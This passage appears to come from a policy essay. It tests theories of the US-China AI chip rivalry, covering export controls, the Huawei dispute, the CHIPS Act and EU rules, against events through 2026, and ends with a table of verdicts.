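When evidence contradicts a claim that the rival is ahead, McNamara's theory implies that spending slows, while Allison and Morris would expect those who benefit from the claim to keep repeating it. At a House hearing in January 2026, legislators and witnesses rejected the fear that China was about to overtake the United States but still warned against selling it better chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Their case did not depend on China being ahead, so it doesn't test either theory. The dispute over Huawei is closer to a test, because the sales went ahead even though Moolenaar had challenged the claim of Chinese progress that helped justify them. Unlike the missile gap, which was used to argue for more weapons spending, this claim supported looser controls.

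| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| What may companies sell to the rival? | The security-race view was right from 2022 until late 2025. After that, the United States sold older chips but still restricted the newest ones and the machines, which is closer to industrial policy. |
| Does a country that is behind buy the rival's better products? | Industrial policy was right about the Chinese government, though fear of an embargo may have contributed. Chinese companies bought what they could, as racers would. |
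| Which companies receive support? | No theory did well. The CHIPS Act rewarded companies that met targets, but Intel got easier terms while it was struggling. |
| Do governments pay for diffusion? | Industrial-policy research was right about China's priorities. American public money went mainly to chip factories, which fits the security-race view better. |
| What happens when evidence contradicts a claim about the rival? | Undecided. The Huawei dispute slightly favours Allison and Morris. |
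| What happens when a large market adopts strict rules? | Mixed. The EU delayed some duties to help its companies compete but kept those for general-purpose models. |
| Does a government ask for less safety when a rival is close? | Mostly no in the Fable case, though the hold need not have slowed research. Faster permits for data centres fit the prediction, but they concern environmental protection. |
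| Will the state tighten its control over AI companies? | Yes. Leung predicted this in 2019, including the use of export controls, but not the partial retreat of 2025. |
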